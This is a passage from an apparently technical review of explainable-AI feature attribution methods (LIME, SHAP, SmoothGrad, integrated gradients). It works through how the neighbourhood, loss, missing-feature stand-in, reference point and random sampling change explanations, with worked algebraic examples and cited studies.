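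| Occlusion | One feature set to zero at a time | Squared error, on the drop in output | $(1,\ 1)$ |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. It adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching features off, and it gives every altered input equal weight when it fits a linear model.

Occlusion fits the framework only loosely. Han and colleagues' table lists it as a squared-error fit to inputs that keep a single feature. Taken literally, this would give $(0,0)$ here, because $x_1x_2^2$ is zero whenever either feature is missing. Their proof instead fits the drop in output when a feature is removed, which does give occlusion's $(1,1)$. But the framework requires that a perfect fit make $g$ equal to $f$, and a perfect fit to the drops doesn't guarantee this. Their proof for integrated gradients also mistakenly multiplies each feature by its own random number. For $x_1x_2^2$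 this would give $(1/3, 1/2)$, which doesn't add up to the output of 1. The table correctly uses one random number shared by all features.

Several popular methods fall outside the framework. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores back through the network by modified rules, and can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so they can't be approximations of that function. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, FullGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, because their attributions can be independent of the model. Versions of SmoothGrad that average the absolute value of the slope don't fit either, because they can never recover a negative weight. Because the framework excludes Grad-CAM, it can't explain why Grad-CAM and LIME highlighted different parts of the embryo images.

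To check the algebra on trained models, Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions with seven methods from Captum, a software library from Meta, and again with their own fitted versions. They tested a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks on each of two datasets, which covered life expectancy and home-equity loans. The two versions of each method gave very similar attributions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one cluster, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed another. Krishna and colleagues, whose team included Han and Lakkaraju, had found a similar split on the COMPAS data.

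### A worked example

We can work out every attribution for the function $x_1x_2^2$ by hand, without random sampling. At $(1,1)$ its output is 1. Its slopes there are $x_2^2 = 1$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2$, so the gradient is $(1,2)$. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Both features equal $\alpha$ on this line, so the slopes are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which average $1/3$ and $2/3$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

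The methods that switch features off use at most four inputs: $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The output is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three. As with $x_1x_2$, occlusion gives each feature 1, and the Shapley value gives each feature $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

For a simple LIME-style fit, give the full input a weight of 1 and each single-feature input a weight of 0.5, and make the line pass through the origin. The input $(0,0)$ then has no effect, and the fit minimises

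$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.5\,w_1^2 + 0.5\,w_2^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = w_2 = 0.4$. If we replace 0.5 with a general weight $c$, each feature gets $1/(2+c)$. This is close to $1/2$ when the single-feature inputs have little weight, and $1/3$ when they have the same weight as the full input. The class of simple functions also affects the result. If the line can have an intercept, a fit that weights all four inputs equally gives each feature $1/2$ instead of $1/3$.

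All of these fits give the two features equal weight, while the gradient and integrated gradients give $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same outputs at the four inputs where both features are 0 or 1. A method that uses only those inputs must therefore explain both functions identically. Gradient-based methods also depend on how the output changes between or around those inputs, where the square has an effect.

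Widening the neighbourhood while keeping the loss fixed can change which feature ranks first. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the average of $x_2^2$ is $1+s^2$ and the average of $2x_1x_2$ is still 2, so SmoothGrad's target quantity is $(1+s^2, 2)$. With $s = 0.5$ this is $(1.25, 2)$ and $x_2$ ranks first, but with $s = 2$ it is $(5, 2)$ and $x_1$ ranks first. The order changes once $s$ exceeds 1, without any estimation error, because a wide neighbourhood contains many inputs where $x_2$ is far from zero and the output is very sensitive to $x_1$.

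Widening a neighbourhood doesn't always reverse a ranking. Suppose we multiply the input by numbers between $a$ and 1, and use gradient matching. The attribution of $x_1$ is $(1+a+a^2)/3$ and that of $x_2$ is always twice as large, so $x_2$ ranks higher for every $a$ from 0 to 1. The result is integrated gradients at $a=0$ and moves to gradient times input as $a$ rises to 1.

Changing the loss doesn't always change the explanation. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME estimate the same quantity when they use the same Gaussian noise. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which equates the covariance between a feature and the output under Gaussian noise with the feature's variance times the average slope. C-LIME's least-squares weight is that covariance divided by that variance,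 so it equals the average slope, which is also what SmoothGrad estimates.

Whether gradient matching and squared error give the same explanation depends on the shape of the noise. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, gradient matching gives a weight of 1 and squared error gives 0.6. We therefore can't predict the effect of changing the loss without knowing the neighbourhood.

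### The no free lunch theorem

If a model is curved, a linear function that fits it well in one place will fit it badly somewhere else. Han and colleagues make this precise in a theorem that they name after the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which show that no algorithm is best on every problem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the simple class can achieve over all inputs:

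$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

According to the theorem, for any explanation $g^*$ whose loss is at most some small $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood of $x_0$ in which the loss of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

To prove this, let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss. The largest loss on the line is then the largest loss of $g^*$ anywhere, which can't be smaller than $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, the smallest maximum loss that any member of $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. The argument works for any kind of model.

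The function $x_1x_2^2$, with both features ranging from 0 to 3, illustrates the theorem. For any linear function, with or without an intercept, the outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$ have the same sum as the outputs at $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$. For $x_1x_2^2$, the first sum is 27 and the second is 0. If a linear function is used to approximate $x_1x_2^2$, the sizes of its errors at these four points must therefore add up to at least 27, so at least one of them is 6.75 or more.

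The function's linear approximation at $(1,1)$ is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. It is very accurate near that point, but at $(3,3)$ it gives 7, while the true output is 27. For this explanation, the bad neighbourhood in the theorem is the line segment from $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$.

The theorem concerns the worst loss in a neighbourhood, but the framework chooses explanations by their average loss. The error along that line reaches 20 but averages only 6. We could bring the average close to 20 by concentrating the neighbourhood around $(3,3)$, but most people would not call that a neighbourhood of $(1,1)$.

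Han and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. If a method ranked the features well, the output should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each method did well on changes like those in its own neighbourhood, so the choice of test largely determines which method does best.

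### The model recovery test

The theorem does not limit explanations when the model itself belongs to the simple class, because $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is then zero and one explanation can be right in every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues use this case to test explanation methods. A method passes if, for a model in the simple class, some setting of the method's noise makes the explanation equal to the model.

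For the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(4,1)$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the model's weights, $(2,3)$. The other five methods return $(8,3)$, the weights multiplied by the input, instead. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained 100 predictions of a linear regression.

They trace the failure to these methods' loss function, which compares the model's output at the altered input with the simple function's output at the change $\xi$, when both should use the altered input. Correcting this would remove the extra factor of $x_i$, so gradient times input would become the plain gradient, and integrated gradients would become the average gradient along the line.

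It seems harsh to call $(8,3)$ a failure, though. These are the amounts each feature adds to this output, and dividing each amount by its feature's value recovers the weight, unless that value is zero. Someone who wants to know where a score of 11 came from would probably prefer $(8,3)$, but predicting the effect of a small change requires $(2,3)$. The test favours slopes because it counts only the model's weights as correct.

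A more serious failure is that a method that only switches a feature on and off can miss its effect. Suppose part of a model is $\sin(\pi x_1)$ and the input has $x_1 = 1$. This term is zero at both $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$, so the method gives $x_1$ no credit for it, although the term's slope at the input is about −3.14. Han and colleagues use sine functions like this to argue that on–off methods are unreliable for continuous features, even with the corrected loss. Comparing only the on and off values also causes the tie between the features of $x_1x_2^2$.

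Their advice follows from the test:

- For continuous features, use SmoothGrad, the gradient or C-LIME, or the corrected versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input.
- For features with only two values, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- For discrete features with more values, design a new method by choosing suitable noise, because none of the eight passes.

This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. SmoothGrad passes the test at any noise level, but for $x_1x_2^2$ it ranks the two features in opposite orders at $s = 0.5$ and $s = 2$. Han and colleagues accept this and leave the user to choose the neighbourhood that suits their purpose.

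### Which neighbourhood matters

The no free lunch theorem guarantees that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, but it may be one that no user cares about. If a bank only wants to know how its model responds to small errors in an applicant's file, it doesn't matter that the explanation fails for someone with ten times the income. This objection is sound, but only helps people who have already decided which changes they care about. An applicant who could clear all three missed payments needs an explanation that holds down to zero missed payments, and the local slope in the loan example doesn't hold that far.

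A smaller neighbourhood is nearly always easier to fit, so we can't use the quality of the fit to choose the neighbourhood. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the best linear fit accounts for about 99% of the variation in output when $s = 0.1$, half when $s = 1$ and a third when $s = 2$. If we chose the neighbourhood with the best fit, we would keep shrinking it until the explanation was just the gradient.

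The gradient, however, may be of very little use for working out the model's other predictions. Adding $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - 1))$ to the worked function never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it changes the gradient at $(1,1)$ from $(1,2)$ to $(11,2)$, which reverses the ranking. SmoothGrad with $s = 0.1$ averages out the added oscillation and gives $(1.01, 2)$.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They suppose that a user knows what type of function the model is and has seen one prediction. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model could otherwise have made on a random sample of other inputs. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is never informative, even if the slopes can't exceed a known limit. It becomes informative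 if there is also a limit on how quickly the slopes can change. An analyst who reports a gradient should therefore also report how stable it is around the input.

A wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues show that if a model's gradient is never larger than $M$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the SmoothGrad or C-LIME explanation by at most $Mr/(2s)$, where $s$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise widens the neighbourhood and halves this limit. But with a wide neighbourhood, the explanation can also reflect model behaviour that is irrelevant to the person concerned.

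*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives an example that we can restate as a loan model. Suppose the model scores homeowners on one pair of features and renters on another. The renters' features do not affect a homeowner's score, but the Shapley value can still give them credit, because it is computed partly from inputs in which the homeowner's housing status is replaced with a random applicant's. When that applicant rents, the model uses the renters' formula. If half of all applicants rent and the features are independent, each of the renters' features gets a quarter of the credit it would get if the renters' formula applied to everyone.

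Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic flaw and find that LIME has it too. It is a flaw if the homeowner wants to know what affected their score given that they own their home. But if they want to know how they compare with applicants in general, half of whom rent, giving some credit to the renters' features is defensible.

Covering more of the input space doesn't guarantee an informative explanation, either. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values can be uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these values depend on inputs far from the one being explained. Such a tree can isolate any finite sample of other inputs in tiny regions, so its predictions there can change without changing the Shapley values. Limiting the tree's depth makes the values informative again.

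The altered inputs may also be impossible in reality. Adding noise separately to an applicant's age and length of credit history can produce a 25-year-old with 20 years of credit. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, point out that models are often erratic on inputs unlike their training data, and that an explanation fitted to such inputs can fit realistic ones less well. The usual measure of fit takes an explanation built at a real input and tests it on altered copies. Li and colleagues propose a "mirrored" measure, which takes explanations built at nearby points and tests them on the real input.

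Realistic inputs seem right for describing how a model treats actual applicants, but an engineer who wants to know how it handles corrupted or manipulated files has good reason to include unrealistic inputs. Replacing a missing feature raises the same problem of choosing between realistic and unrealistic inputs.

The analyst has to choose the width of the noise as well as its kind. Amoukou and Brunel cite earlier theoretical work showing that, with some settings, LIME can give an important feature zero weight. The analyst can't check the width against a true list of local importances, because researchers define importance in several ways and no such list exists. Amoukou and Brunel avoid setting a width by grouping inputs for which the same features matter and measuring importance within each group. But their method still needs a measure of importance, a way of forming the groups and a rule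 for assigning new inputs to them. Sarpong and Commey treat the neighbourhood as a modelling assumption and ask researchers to report it alongside the attribution.

Han and colleagues write that once the neighbourhood is specified, the best explanation is the one their framework gives for it. This is true only if the loss is specified too. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, show how much the loss can matter. They explained neural networks on 16 datasets with yes/no features, using ten predictions from each and at most five non-zero weights per explanation. They compared LIME with an optimiser of their own, whose explanations must reproduce the model's output exactly at the original input. Both used the same altered inputs, and Koriche and colleagues scored them in two ways:

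- **Fidelity error** is the average squared gap between the explanation and the model over the whole neighbourhood.
- **Relevance error** covers only the altered inputs that the explanation scores the same as the original. It measures how far the model's output for them differs from its output for the original.

LIME had a lower average fidelity error than the optimiser on 14 of the 16 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15 and an equal one on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against the optimiser's 0.227, and its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. LIME can score better on fidelity because it doesn't have to match the model at the original input, but this also makes its relevance error worse. The comparison somewhat favours the optimiser, since Koriche and colleagues designed it with relevance in mind. Still, an analyst who cared about average accuracy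 would usually pick LIME, while one who wanted to know whether similar cases get the same decision would pick the optimiser.

Koriche and colleagues also prove that the two errors can't differ as much in a narrow neighbourhood. For an explanation with five weights that matches the model at the original input, the relevance error is at most 32 times the fidelity error when each feature has an even chance of flipping. When about one feature in seven flips, the limit falls to 2.2 times. LIME's explanations don't have to match the model at the original input, so these limits don't apply to them. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the width, LIME's relevance error stayed about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as the optimiser's, even in the narrowest neighbourhood.

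## How the stand-in for a missing feature changes an explanation

A model that takes ten inputs can't run on nine, so measuring a feature's contribution requires deciding what "without the feature" means. One option is to train a new model on the other nine inputs, but the explanation then compares two models, and a Shapley value would need a separate model for every subset of features. Most methods keep the original model and replace the feature's value with a stand-in. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that simulate removing features, with stand-ins ranging from zeros and blurred image patches to random draws from the data.

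### Three kinds of stand-in

The Shapley value depends on $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Let $x_S$ be the values of those features, $\bar S$ the set of missing features and $X$ a random case from the data. There are three usual definitions of $v$:

- **Fixed reference:** $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Every missing feature takes its value from one chosen input $x'$.
- **Marginal:** $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$. The missing values come from random cases, whatever the values of the present features, and $v$ is the average output.
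- **Conditional:** $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$. The missing values come only from cases that match the input on the present features.

Suppose a bank wants to remove the length of credit history from a 25-year-old's file. It could substitute a fixed reference, such as zero years. Marginal draws would include the 40-year histories of applicants in their sixties, while conditional draws would use only the histories of other 25-year-olds.

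Even with a fixed reference, the choice of value can decide which feature gets the credit. For $f = x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, three references give three different answers:

| Reference | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

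As with integrated gradients, a feature gets no credit if its value equals its reference. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest using this to leave features out of an explanation. If a bank wants to tell a declined applicant only about things the applicant can change, it can pick a reference with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that somebody has to choose the reference, and that often no choice is compelling. In that case they suggest averaging over many references drawn from the data, which gives the marginal version.

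Averaging over many references is different from using the average as a reference. Suppose both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Using the average input, $(0,0)$, as a fixed reference gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Marginal draws give $(1,0)$, because $x_2^2$ averages 1 over the draws, so removing $x_2$ makes no difference on average.

Some methods called "marginal" draw all the missing features from the same case, and others draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is $f = x_1x_2$, where the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. At $(1,1)$, each feature gets an attribution of 0.25 when missing features are drawn from the same case and 0.375 when they are drawn separately.

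### Two exact answers for one prediction

The choice between marginal and conditional draws matters when features are correlated. For example, the model $f = x_1$ doesn't use $x_2$. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the input is $(1,1)$. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, conditional draws of $x_1$ average 0.8, while marginal draws ignore the correlation and average 0.

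| | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.6, 0.4) |

In the conditional version, $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its average contribution is 0.4. The marginal and conditional results are both exact. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between marginal and conditional explanations of a prediction comes entirely from dependence between features, so the two are the same when features are independent.

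The conditional answer can look even stranger. At the input $(0.2, 1)$, it gives $x_1$ a credit of −0.2 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.4. The model uses only $x_1$, and its value here is above average, but its credit is negative because that value is lower than we would expect given $x_2 = 1$.

The dispute over these two versions started with a mismatch in KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined its target with conditional expectations, but the algorithm draws the missing features as if they were independent of the present ones, so its results are marginal. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as an error in the algorithm and built estimators to correct it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the error was in the definition, not the algorithm.

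### The case for marginal draws

Janzing and colleagues argue from causation. A model's output depends only on its input numbers, so to find the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they would normally be, even if the real-world quantities move together. For example, changing the income on an application form doesn't change the age on the form. Averaging the output under this kind of intervention gives exactly the marginal value function, and we don't need to know how income and age affect each other in the world.

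A feature the model doesn't use therefore always gets zero credit. Shapley's similar condition requires zero only for players who never change $v$. In the conditional version, $x_2$ changes $v$ even though the model doesn't use it, so it can get credit without breaking Shapley's condition.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor who sees credit on a sensitive feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

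Conditional credit can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, and the data contain only the cases $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output. But with $x_1 = 1$, the conditional credit of $x_2$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9 when $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1. In these data $x_1$ is always 1 when $x_2 = 0$, so the output is higher on average when $x_2 = 0$. Someone who used the credit to judge how $x_2$ affects the model's output would get the direction backwards.

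### The case for conditional draws

Marginal draws produce combinations of values that rarely occur. In the correlated example, when $x_1 = 1$, they give an $x_2$ below −1 about 16% of the time, but only about one in 740 real cases with $x_1 = 1$ has such an $x_2$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a more extreme case, a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Almost any marginal draw of the third feature breaks this rule, so the model has to produce an output for a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

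Suppose that two yes/no features are always equal, with both values equally common. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then give the same output for every case that can occur. At $(1,1)$, marginal Shapley values give all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second, while conditional Shapley values are $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both. The marginal explanations differ only because the models differ on impossible inputs, and that difference doesn't affect the decision about a person whose record is accurate.

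Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible for a model's developers to manipulate its explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Covert and colleagues argue on more theoretical grounds that if we treat the model's output with some features missing as a prediction from partial information, only conditional draws are consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. This seems right if $v(S)$ is meant to describe what we can infer about the output from the present features. Janzing and colleagues instead want $v(S)$ to describe what happens to the output when someone sets those features.

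An auditor may want an explanation to give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, a lender can leave race out of its model but still use postcodes that reveal it. Marginal values give race zero, but Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional values can reveal such a proxy, because race helps to predict the features that the model does use. An auditor can therefore use marginal values to check whether the formula contains race, and conditional values to check whether the scores carry information about it. A conditional value of 0.4 for $x_2$ could come from direct use or from correlation, but comparing it with the marginal value separates the two. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) takes a similar approach, splitting the Shapley value to combine both versions.

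The choice of stand-in can reverse the advice someone gets. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, sorting the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under KernelSHAP. They consider their estimate more trustworthy, but the true conditional values for this dataset are unknown.

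### Experiments that assume the answer

Both sides ran simulations, and each side's preferred version had the lower error. In one of Aas and colleagues' simulations with ten features, KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.18 and their best estimator 0.20, measured as distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error as distance from $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient. For a linear model, this is exactly the marginal Shapley value. We can use these experiments to judge how well each program estimates a given quantity, but not to decide which quantity to estimate.

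In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested marginal and conditional values on tasks. They argue that marginal values are "true to the model", that conditional values are "true to the data", and that the right choice depends on the application.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the marginal value is exactly the change in the log odds from resetting that feature. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. Still, the test suits someone who wants to know which entries in the file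 drove the score.

The second task was to find genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to genes that the lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want those genes on the list.

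Chen and colleagues also found a simpler remedy. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, marginal values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. The conditional values had mostly been compensating for a model that summarized the data poorly. When the purpose is to learn about the world, it may be better to change the model than the explanation.

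### What conditional values require

Conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists, including features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They added body mass index, which isn't an input to the model, to the list of features to explain. It received credit, and the other features' relative importance fell.

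Kumar and colleagues prove that adding even an exact copy of a feature changes the result. Adding a copy of $x_2$ to the correlated example lowers the conditional value of $x_1$ from 0.6 to 0.47 and gives $x_2$ and its copy 0.27 each. The two unused features together now get more credit than $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, even though the model's outputs haven't changed. An auditor could therefore make a feature look less important by listing more features that correlate with it. Marginal values stay at 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the rest.

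Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the values for each. This fault also comes from the feature list. In their example, each separate model has one listed feature and the combined model has two. If we list both features for all three models, the values add up.

Some researchers limit this freedom by using knowledge of how features relate. *RelShap* (2026) considers a model $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$ in which $x_2$ is calculated from $x_1$ and averages 2.5. When $x_2 = b$, marginal draws give $x_2$ a credit of $\beta(b - 2.5)$. If the method takes into account that $x_1$ determines $x_2$, half of this credit moves to $x_1$. Another proposal, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and $x_2$ would then get no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant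 limitation that such results depend so much on prior knowledge.

Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate. An analyst rarely knows them, and with $d$ features there are up to $2^d$ subsets to condition on. One method is to use only the training cases that match the input exactly, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value in the input is unique, as is common with continuous features. Knowing any one feature then picks out a single case, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with an equal share whatever the model is. Accepting near matches avoids this, but in the diabetes data the attributions changed with how close a match had to be.

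Newer estimators assume a particular shape for the distribution or train a separate model of it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many other tables. Software seldom reports the uncertainty in the results. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two current packages offer conditional estimates without confidence intervals of proven reliability. The paper supplies such intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset, but not for a single applicant's explanation. Marginal estimates also vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), pairs of runs on a diabetes dataset agreed on the top three features 77.0% of the time with marginal draws and 83.9% with conditional ones.

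Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in the right setting. Three years later, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) noted that the debate about when to use each version was still going on. For explaining one decision by one model, the marginal version seems the better default, because it can't give credit to a feature the model doesn't use and doesn't change when someone adds a copy of a feature. It is a weak default when the features are strongly correlated, since much of the explanation may depend on inputs that don't exist.

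### References and preprocessing in neural networks

Explanations can depend on a reference that nobody consciously chose. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some are better than others. They sort the methods into four groups:

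| What the method measures | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the output to small changes | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Contribution relative to a built-in reference, usually zero | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Contribution relative to a reference the user picks | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Contribution relative to the average prediction | DeepSHAP, expected gradients |

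The last two methods average DeepLIFT or integrated gradients over many references from the data.

Koenen and Wright illustrate the groups with a network trained on data in which the outcome is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4$ plus noise. On average, $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 2. Suppose the network has learned this formula perfectly and is given a case with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 2.5$. The gradient is 1 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a reference of zero, their contributions are 1.5 and 2.5, so $x_2$ ranks higher. With the averages as the reference, the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, so $x_1$ ranks higher.

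Preprocessing can make this switch unnoticed. Developers often standardise a feature before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero stands for the average. In the loan model from the opening example, gradient times input attributes 1.60 points to card use for an applicant who has used 80% of the credit limit. If the average applicant has used 50% and the bank standardises card use, the same method attributes 0.60 points to it, even though the model's scores are identical.

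To measure such effects, Koenen and Wright simulated data with 12 features whose true effects they knew, trained networks on the data and repeated each set-up 200 times. They scored each method by how well its attributions for a feature correlated with that feature's true effects across 1,000 test cases. Most methods correlated well with the true effects and largely agreed when numeric features were standardised, and also when each category had its own yes/no column. The exceptions were the gradient group and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that weights positive and negative contributions differently.

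Methods with a reference of zero got worse and less stable as the effects became more non-linear when features were either left unscaled or divided by their largest absolute value. Coding categories as 1, 2, 3 and so on caused similar problems. Differences in the networks' accuracy don't explain the results for scaling, because $R^2$ differed by no more than 0.03 for each type of effect. Using each feature's average as the reference largely fixed the explanations for methods that allow a choice of reference.

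The scoring rule favours this conclusion to some extent. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so two methods get the same score if one always gives a feature two points more than the other. A shift like this reversed the ranking of $x_1$ and $x_2$ above. A correct gradient for a linear effect also earns no credit, because it is the same for every case and so can't correlate with anything. When Koenen and Wright say that their results contradict the disagreement problem, they mean that attributions for one feature rise and fall together across cases. Krishna and colleagues compared the order of features within one case, which can still differ between methods. Koenen and Wright found both patterns in their own network for the COMPAS data.

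The simulated features were also independent, so marginal and conditional draws had the same target. The features didn't interact either, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value had the same target for any given reference. The simulations show that changing the reference is enough to produce disagreement, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement on real data it accounts for.

In a final simulation, Koenen and Wright tested the same methods on 20 generated features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and counted how many of those ten each method ranked in its top ten. The plain gradient, among the worst methods in the earlier tests, was nearly perfect here for linear effects and for categories. Methods that use the average as a single reference did noticeably worse than before, because they give an important feature almost no credit whenever its value is close to average.

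## How random sampling changes an explanation

Two runs of LIME on the same loan application can rank the reasons differently even when the model, neighbourhood, loss and reference all stay the same. This is because LIME estimates each feature's weight from random samples, and new samples give new estimates. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that a feature can even appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next.

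### Where chance enters a LIME run

For a model of tabular data, a LIME run has five steps, which Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe in detail:

1. Draw altered inputs. Each feature gets a random value from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, independently of the other features.
2. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original.
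3. Run the model on every altered input.
4. Select the top features, usually with a lasso, which sets most weights to zero and keeps as many features as the user asked for.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the selected features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Only the drawing of altered inputs is random. Different draws change the fitted weights slightly, which can be enough to change which feature takes the last place in the top five. The final regression then uses a different set of features, which can also change the coefficients of the other four.

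### KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad

KernelSHAP randomly samples the masks that decide which features to keep. It also often fills in the missing features from a random sample of cases, called the background data.

Randomly sampled masks add noise only when features interact. If each feature contributes separately to the output, as in the loan model, KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled masks are varied enough to separate the features' effects, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*.

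The background data add noise even in the loan model. Suppose applicants use 50% of their credit limit on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and KernelSHAP fills in missing values from 100 random applicants. For the applicant who has used 80%, the attribution to card use averages 0.60 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.06. Sampling more masks would not reduce this error. If the analyst defines those 100 people as the comparison group, the error disappears, but another analyst who uses a different 100 people will get a different answer.

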